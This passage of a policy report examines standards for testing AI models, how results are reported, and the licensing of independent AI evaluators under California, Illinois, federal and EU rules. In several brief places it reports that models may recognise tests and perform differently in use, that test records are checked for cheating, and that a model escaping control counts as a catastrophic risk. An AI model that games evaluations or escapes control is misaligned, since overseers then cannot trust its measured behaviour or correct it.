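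*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, also proposes a registry of metrics, in which designers would state exactly what each metric means, who or what judges the answers, and how they combine the results. It treats maintenance as part of a benchmark's quality. None of this advice is binding, so a designer can ignore it and still publish a popular benchmark.

### How to run a test

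NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is the first guide of its kind from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes. The Network completed it in July 2026 for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic grading. It takes them through these steps:

1. Decide what the evaluation is for, and define the ability to be measured.
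2. Choose a benchmark that measures this ability, read some of its questions, and check that it is neither too easy nor too hard.
3. Write down how to prompt the models and score their answers.
4. Adjust the prompts and settings on questions that won't count towards the final score.
5. Do a small trial run, then the full run, and keep complete records of both.
6. Read the records for signs of cheating, refusals and technical faults.

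Grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

According to NAAIMES, tuning on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Heron's 500-question test would then have 100 to 150 questions for the final score. If that score were 73%, its standard error would rise from 2.0 points to between 3.6 and 4.4.

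NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of tuning questions matters more than their share. Heron's evaluator might do better to tune on 100 questions and keep 400, which would give a standard error of about 2.2 points.

A company that hosts a model may serve a compressed or wrongly configured copy, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large gaps. This is sensible, but an evaluator who looks for faults only when a score seems too low will tend to push results up towards the developer's figures. Checking a few unsurprising results just as carefully would reduce this bias.

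The guide doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards, propensity tests and the special problems of testing agents. UK AISI reports that the Network will focus particularly on agents next. In December 2025, the Network's members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but UK AISI noted that the field had not settled on how to do it. The hospital group needs a test of the whole system because it will use Heron with its own instructions, inbox and nurses.

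The Network built its guide on AI 800-2, a draft NIST released in January 2026 that also covers how to analyse and report results. A companion document, AI 800-3, proposes a family of statistical models that can separate effects such as a question's difficulty from an AI model's ability. NIST tried the approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

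NIST is also preparing a more general standard for testing AI. In its "zero drafts" project, the agency writes a first version of a standard and hands it to the private-sector bodies that normally develop standards. NIST's *Outline* (2025) treats evaluation as the broad activity and testing as one strictly specified, repeatable method of doing it. It also distinguishes verification, which would check whether Heron meets its developer's specification, from validation, which would check whether it meets the hospital group's needs. A model could pass verification but fail validation if the specification omitted urgent messages.

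The outline recommends no particular methods, because NIST thinks the field is developing too quickly. When the draft is ready, NIST will send it to the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC's work on AI. That committee may decline to propose it, and ISO/IEC may decline to take it up. In July 2026, 16 months after announcing the project, NIST still listed only an outline for this standard.

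NIST has produced other drafts in the meantime. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments for their own needs. In November the agency asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, which US agencies now write instead of AI. Uplift is how much a system improves people's ability to do a task.

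### How to report results

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark if testers use different harnesses, the software that runs and scores the test. Testers using different harnesses have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One harness might check which letter the model picks, while another might compare the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer.

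Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, created a common format that makes such differences visible. Each record can include:

- who ran the test, and whether they were the developer or an outsider
- which model they tested, and how they accessed it
- settings such as temperature
- what the score means, including whether higher or lower is better
- the model's answer to each question, if available

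Software converts results from three popular harnesses into this format, and volunteers have added results from papers and leaderboards. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, translated from 31 formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the results would cost up to $370,000, even without the expensive tests of agents.

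Recording what a score means can matter as much as recording the score. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The same predictions by Llama-2-7B on one text give a perplexity of 5.47 if testers divide the total error by the number of tokens, but 8.79 if they divide by the number of words.

Answers to individual questions can also reveal mistakes that an average score would hide. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 public benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the official score for a model called Pythia was low because a technical fault had left its answers blank, and these scored zero. The rerun produced real answers.

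Testers can leave fields blank, so the database can include old and incomplete results. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of results give the temperature and 27% identify the platform that ran the model. When every result is counted equally, only 2% identify the platform, because the largest sources rarely do.

The format doesn't guarantee that a developer will disclose a setting or that the tester recorded it correctly. If two results conflict, the database keeps both, so a reader can see the conflict but may not be able to resolve it.

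*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for requiring the release of results on every question. An evaluator could do this and keep its test private by publishing a code number for each question and whether the model got it right. Readers could then do a paired comparison of two models without seeing the questions. Some secrecy would still be necessary. Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible but, as UK AISI explains, would withhold details that could help people build weapons or defeat safeguards.

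### Who is competent to run a test?

Kalkar and colleagues draw on three international standards that deal with the organisation doing the work:

| Standard | Whom it covers | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Checking that an evaluator can produce valid results |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisations that run proficiency tests | Giving several evaluators the same problem and comparing their answers |
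| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Checking that an auditor can judge a developer's procedures |

ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI work. An auditor might confirm that Heron's developer assesses risks before each release, names somebody to manage them and investigates complaints. The developer could pass this audit even if Heron missed 5% of urgent messages. A test of Heron would measure the missed messages, but it wouldn't show whether the developer was likely to handle the next fault well. Buyers who see "ISO-certified" in an advertisement for an AI product could easily assume that the product itself had been tested.

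Of the three standards, only ISO/IEC 42006 is specifically about AI, and it concerns audits of management systems. ISO/IEC 17025 is closer to what a model evaluator does, but someone would have to work out what counts as a valid method for testing a language model.

Proficiency tests could help identify good evaluators. An organiser might give ten evaluators the same model with a hidden flaw and see which of them find it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such exercises into routine work, so that evaluators can't make a special effort for them. But if all ten relied on the same faulty grader, they could all reach the same wrong conclusion. An evaluator therefore needs evidence both that its method works and that its staff can apply it.

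Under accreditation, a separate body would confirm that evaluators are competent and impartial. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for independent evaluations, mostly covers access, independence and disclosure, so an evaluator could meet it without being competent.

In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says he would build accreditation first. He says clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work. Accreditation would have to be specific to the type of evaluation, because being good at testing AI classroom tutors doesn't show that a firm can test models for hacking ability.

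### MMLU against the standards

Suppose Heron's developer hires an outside evaluator to run MMLU and wants to advertise the score to hospitals. Here is how the test would fare:

| Requirement | What happens with MMLU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A score for random guessing (*BetterBench*) | Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% | Passes |
| Public questions and code (*BetterBench*) | Anyone can download them, so models may have trained on them | Passes, with a serious drawback |
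| Separate questions for tuning (NAAIMES) | The benchmark comes with separate development, validation and test sets | Passes |
| Suitable difficulty (NAAIMES) | The best models score close together near the top | Fails as a way to compare them |
| A full record of the test (*Every Eval Ever*) | The format has fields for the harness and settings | Passes if the evaluator fills them in |
| An accredited evaluator | No scheme exists | Not covered |
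| A minimum score for use in hospitals | Nobody has set one | Not covered |

Even if the evaluator did everything right, the hospital group would not know how many urgent messages Heron would miss. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what evaluators intend. NAAIMES asks evaluators to consider this, but no standard contains evidence linking MMLU scores to safe sorting of messages. If a model recognises the test, NAAIMES asks evaluators only to report the signs they see and discuss what these might mean. *BetterBench* doesn't score when a benchmark should be retired, because its researchers could assess only benchmarks still in use.

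The hospital group's own test of 600 urgent messages would lose points on *BetterBench* because its data is private and no journal has reviewed it. The group would still learn much more from it than from MMLU. A buyer should use these standards to find faults in a relevant test, not to choose between a relevant test and an irrelevant one.

### Why shared standards are hard to agree

Methods can become outdated before a standards committee has finished discussing them. After a workshop in April, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing practices don't suit agents that act on their own over long periods. ARC Prize changed how it reports scores about two months after OpenAI criticised its harness, much faster than an international committee could act. Consulting more people usually improves a standard but delays it, and NIST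 reports that those it consulted want both speed and a wider range of expertise.

Detailed rules also encourage box-ticking. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation could be reduced to checklists that leave out scientific rigour and local context. For example, an evaluator could satisfy a checklist item on contamination with a single vague sentence. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the paper, told Fathom that a standard should state what an evaluator must accomplish instead of prescribing an exact test. Such a standard leaves room for judgement but makes it harder to prove that an evaluator broke the rules.

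Published methods are easier to game. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that as developers and their models learn what evaluators look for, models come to perform for the test and may behave differently in use. This is a stronger argument against publishing test questions than against publishing rules. A new NIST programme keeps its test data from developers but uses the same metrics and scoring for every model, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Rules that require error bars or full records are also harder to exploit, because a developer that publishes error bars just to comply still provides the information the rule was meant to obtain.

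Developers help write the rules they will have to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, drew on its member firms' expertise in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). NIST also based AI 800-2 partly on its work with leading American AI organisations. Standards written without developers would probably contain technical mistakes, but developers have an interest in rules that their current practices already satisfy.

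Established evaluation firms could also benefit from an expensive accreditation scheme that kept out new competitors. Governments want influence too, and NIST (2026) has said it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the International Network's discussions.

Experts disagree about which risks matter most. Kalkar and colleagues object to the focus on catastrophes. They also cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same circles and share ideas about risk, so both may overlook the same problems. Chowdhury's clients have asked about an assistant that might distract drivers, a much more ordinary risk than biological weapons. A common standard can require evaluators to name the risks they tested and those they left out, but better measurement alone can't settle which risk deserves more money.

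### Wait, or set minimum rules now?

There are good reasons to wait before standardising evaluation methods. A bad standard can last for years once contracts and laws refer to it, and a certificate based on an unproven method could make buyers less careful. A large consultancy can afford a compliance department to handle new rules, but a small evaluator with expertise in Kiswahili or paediatrics might have to spend its testing budget on paperwork. NIST's decision to leave specific methods out of its proposed standard is therefore reasonable.

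But waiting to set standards also causes problems. Chowdhury told Fathom that she has to help clients define a good result "a hundred percent of the time" because clear standards don't exist. Each project starts from scratch, and buyers can't compare results from different firms. Fathom wants baseline criteria that act as "floors, not ceilings", so evaluators must cover certain points but can go further. Fathom and Chowdhury both stand to gain from a larger evaluation market, but the two LLaMA scores show that the difficulty they describe is real.

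Kalkar and colleagues propose introducing rules in stages. Oversight bodies would start with what they can already check, such as an evaluator's expertise, quality control and conflicts of interest. They would require particular methods once researchers had shown that those methods work. Until then, an evaluator would have to tell the client when no reliable method exists for a question. Small evaluators could meet some requirements more simply, for example with written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance team.

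This is the better approach because much of what buyers need doesn't depend on unsettled science. An evaluator can already publish a full score report, keep its records, and separate its tuning questions from its final ones. Most of these rules would apply equally well to next year's agents. Pass marks for dangerous capabilities should wait for better evidence. For a narrower use such as Heron's, the hospital group can already set its own limit for missed urgent messages and require the evaluator to report the full result.

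## Who licenses evaluators, and what does the law require?

The hospital group can refuse to buy Heron if it misses too many urgent messages, but the group has no power over an evaluator that tests models badly. A government can decide who may evaluate AI systems and remove evaluators that do poor work. By late 2026, several American states had passed laws about outside evaluators, and a bill in Congress proposed a national licensing scheme. Of these states, only Illinois requires developers to hire an outside evaluator, starting in 2028.

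### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a way to regulate AI without officials writing detailed technical rules. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

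Suppose a state decided that AI systems in hospitals must miss fewer than 1% of urgent messages. The state would let each private regulator choose how to test Heron, and would then check how many patients had waited too long. If one regulator's clients kept missing 3%, the state would revoke that regulator's licence.

This design works only if the state can measure the outcome for itself. It must also be mandatory, because a company that disliked strict regulators could otherwise go without one. In Fathom's IVO model, by contrast, AI companies opt in, in return for a trusted signal and "legal clarity", according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

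### How California's SB 813 changed

The 2025 version of California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, was close to Fathom's model. The state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. The law firm Pillsbury called the benefit to developers a "certification shield". If Heron had marked a message about chest pain as routine and the patient had sued, a certified developer could have defeated the claim unless the harm came from intentional misconduct.

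A later version would have had the court presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the patient proved otherwise. The law that passed in September 2026 gives developers less protection still. Its final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Heron's developer could submit its audit, and the court would weigh it with the other evidence.

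The bill also lost its safety standards. As late as July 2026, it would have had a seven-member commission write two sets, one for compliance with state law and one to recognise systems that went well beyond it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

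Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency will judge the evaluators. The law doesn't create a commission or require the state to write safety standards for AI systems. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers the applicant's expertise and independence from the companies it assesses. California will therefore approve evaluators without specifying what results they should demand. Two IVOs could legally set different limits for missed urgent messages. It is also unclear which standards an audit must follow to count in court. The most likely candidates are existing standards that the agency identifies while writing its criteria.

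The agency can suspend an IVO for misleading reports, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Harm caused by a system the IVO had approved is not a listed ground for suspension, although the agency could treat repeated cases as a sign of incompetence. In a regulatory market, such harm would be the main reason to revoke a licence.

The law sets a deadline of 1 January 2028 for the criteria and procedures but no date for approving the first IVO, although Kalkar and colleagues give 2028 as the date by which IVOs must be designated. The law also states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California.

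### Other American measures

The main American measures differ in whether they oblige developers to do anything:

| | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since September 2026 | Law since May 2026 | Law since July 2026 | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 |
| Duty on developers | None | None | Yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028 | Yearly audit of large frontier developers; continuous assessment of very large ones |
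| Who approves evaluators | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | No licensing body, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Department of Commerce, for IVOs |
| What evaluators examine | AI risks, and controls for complying with state law | AI systems, against risk standards set by the state | Compliance with the law's rules on catastrophic risk | Whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk acceptable |
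| Legal benefit | A court may consider the audit | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases | None known | Immunity for IVOs, not developers |

Kalkar and colleagues identify the Connecticut law as HB 5222, while an industry letter to the California committee says the pilot is in SB 5. Ohio is considering voluntary licences, and Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors. According to the California committee's account of the bill as passed, the auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any serious deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary. In 2026, NPR reported a claim that no law requires third-party evaluation, which was correct about the duties in force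 at the time.

Such an audit need not include any test of a model. If Heron's developer were large enough, an auditor could confirm that it had published a safety plan and followed it, without checking whether the plan was any good. Fathom's opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, makes the same distinction between auditing a company's promises and an "independent crash test of the products themselves". If "evaluation" means testing the model itself, NPR's claim will remain true of Illinois even after 2028.

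### A federal licence for verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would come closest to a regulatory market. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an IVO. For them, the system would work like this:

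1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce licenses IVOs that are independent of the AI industry and have an adequate plan for their assessments.
2. The developer hires one and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and staff.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
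5. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can restrict or suspend the model.

The third step matters most for independence. The developer still chooses its IVO and could look for a lenient one, but it couldn't hide a bad report from the government. A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could cost a company that only just met the revenue threshold more than a fifth of its annual revenue, though it would matter much less to the largest companies.

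The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more useful model could therefore pass at a level of risk that would fail a less useful one. An IVO would have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and evaluators have little practice at estimating benefits. Two IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model should pass.

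The 10²⁶ threshold is another weakness. The Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model could fall outside the law.

The new office would also have only 180 days to write three sets of regulations, including the licensing rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill says little about the office itself and defines the Under Secretary in one sentence, as someone the Secretary of Commerce appoints.

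If the bill passed, it would override the Illinois audits, possibly before the first one took place. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the state laws the bill targets, along with frontier safety laws in California and New York. States could still regulate how hospitals and other customers use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026 and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

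### The White House accord

While Congress considered the bill, the White House pursued a voluntary accord. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that companies should establish: internal controls on models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports.

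Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It leaves open making these steps law later. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". That poorly describes the third layer, which calls for an outsider.

NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that some of the companies were already taking these steps or had promised to. The accord's effect may be mostly political. Officials had distrusted the leading evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser,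 had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

This distrust would matter under a licensing law too. An official who thought the best-qualified evaluators were ideologues could refuse to license them, or license only firms that shared the government's views. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on licences, but a political appointee would make the decision.

### Europe and other jurisdictions

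The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, also asks them to use independent outside evaluators. The Code makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Few evaluators are available, so the second exception could apply often.

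The European Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do it. These evaluators work for the Commission, so the developer can't choose a lenient one. Draft rules published by the Commission in March 2026 would let it demand a model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission could also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

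The draft was weaker on evaluators' independence, according to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The draft considered an expert's ties to developers over the previous 12 months, whereas the EU's medicines agency looks back three years at employment and its food safety authority looks back five at a wider range of interests. Ties only had to be "taken into account", and experts didn't have to declare them. The draft set no minimum time for an evaluation and didn't require the Commission to publish the results.

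Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, would phase in the strictest rules. Until August 2028 he would admit people who had come straight from a developer, because there are too few other experts. After that, a conflict of interest in the previous year would exclude them. Throughout, he would bar evaluators from joining a developer for 12 months after an assignment, to keep them from softening reports in the hope of a job. This order is sensible because the Commission would lose less expertise by restricting evaluators' future jobs than by excluding people for their past ones.

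Elsewhere, binding duties to evaluate are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas, which included evaluation and incident reporting, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

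Almost all the public evaluation bodies in the survey also lacked the power to act on their findings. If one found that Heron was dangerous, it could publish a warning, but another authority would have to stop the sale. Some of these countries may have little leverage over the developers, which are based abroad. The countries have more control over local hospitals and other buyers, and could require them to ask for an evaluation before signing a contract.

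### One verifier or many?

Supporters of competing IVOs argue that no government alone can keep up with the science. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act because it uses the industry's specialists and leaves the Commerce Department to set licensing criteria. Fathom adds that licensed bodies can improve their methods without waiting for a new law, and that the government can remove those whose work fails.

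Representative Josh Gottheimer would have a government agency review the most advanced models instead. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, reports that he has said third-party audits alone aren't enough. A public agency doesn't need to please clients, so it would avoid the leniency seen in New York's emissions tests. But a single agency's mistakes would affect every model, and the agency would be exposed to political pressure.

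The threat of losing their licences is supposed to keep competing IVOs strict. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to pose unacceptable risks, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO's record could look perfect for years. If its clients had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance of none in five years (0.98⁵).

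The government would therefore have to check the work itself. The bill would let the Under Secretary order another assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. This resembles the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat, where auditors became more accurate. Several competing IVOs are probably better than one agency if the government makes these checks regularly, but otherwise it would have little reason to trust any of the licences it had issued.

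Fathom also wants the government to have ways to push a developer to fix a weakness before it becomes an emergency. Under the bill as introduced, the Secretary could restrict a model only when a catastrophe was imminent, even if an IVO had reported the same weakness every six months and found the developer's plan inadequate each time.

### Voluntary or compulsory?

A voluntary scheme can start before the science is settled, and evaluators can learn from willing companies, but companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a qualified third party should have to test advanced models, much as aircraft are tested. He named four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Anthropic already invites outside evaluators, so compulsory testing would change less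 for it than for a rival that doesn't invite them.

California's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations replied, in a letter about a related state bill, that the market for AI audits was "virtually non-existent". Their members would have to pay for audits, but the shortage of auditors is real. By July 2026, California's legislature had considered compulsory audits in several bills, covering frontier models, health care and chatbots for children, but had not enacted any audit requirement.

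The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with the shortage of IVOs by delaying the duty to hire one. Very large developers would have a year from the date when the government first licensed an IVO with room for a client. But that single licence would set the deadline for all of them. If only one or two IVOs were ready after a year, they could charge what they liked, and a developer they turned away would be breaking the law through no fault of its own. Commentary by amuse on X compares this to a bridge inspection law under which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. It would be safer to start the year once there were enough IVOs to give each developer a choice.

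### Should a certificate protect a developer in court?

Legal protection is meant to attract companies to a voluntary scheme. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios' *Bill spotlight* in 2025 that certified companies would meet a higher standard than the rest of the industry, though he acknowledged that some risk would remain. A developer that spends heavily on safety might reasonably expect a court to take that into account.

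The strongest form of protection would have left patients to bear the losses from evaluators' mistakes. If an IVO had wrongly certified Heron, the patient with chest pain might have lost her case without a court considering whether the developer had been careless. California's final rule avoids most of this problem, but it gives developers less reason to take part. A developer may be able to show its test results to a court anyway, so much of the demand for IVOs in California may have to come from insurers and large customers.

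The FRONTIER Act would instead make a licensed evaluator (IVO) immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Some protection is justified, because a single billion-dollar claim would bankrupt almost any evaluator, and few would take the work at that risk. But this immunity would cover even gross negligence. A cap on damages would let small evaluators survive while still giving them a financial reason to be careful.

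### Catastrophes only, or everyday harms too?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escape control. If Heron delayed care for 200 patients a year, one at a time, the harm wouldn't qualify.

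Kalkar and colleagues object to this focus, citing a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. But they don't call for verifying every system. The same model might need verification for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

There is a case for dealing with catastrophes first, because evaluators are scarce and lawsuits do little to deter a company from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. Hospitals already have regulators and insurers, while hardly anyone oversees a model that a developer uses only internally.

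But everyday harms are a better test of whether licensing works. A state could count how many urgent messages Heron missed and compare the number with the IVO's prediction. Within a year or two it could tell a careful IVO from a careless one, which it couldn't do by waiting for a catastrophe. Connecticut's pilot, which covers AI systems in use and has no more than five IVOs, is small enough to try this. The state would need to collect figures on the harm each certified system causes and publish them with the name of the IVO that approved it.
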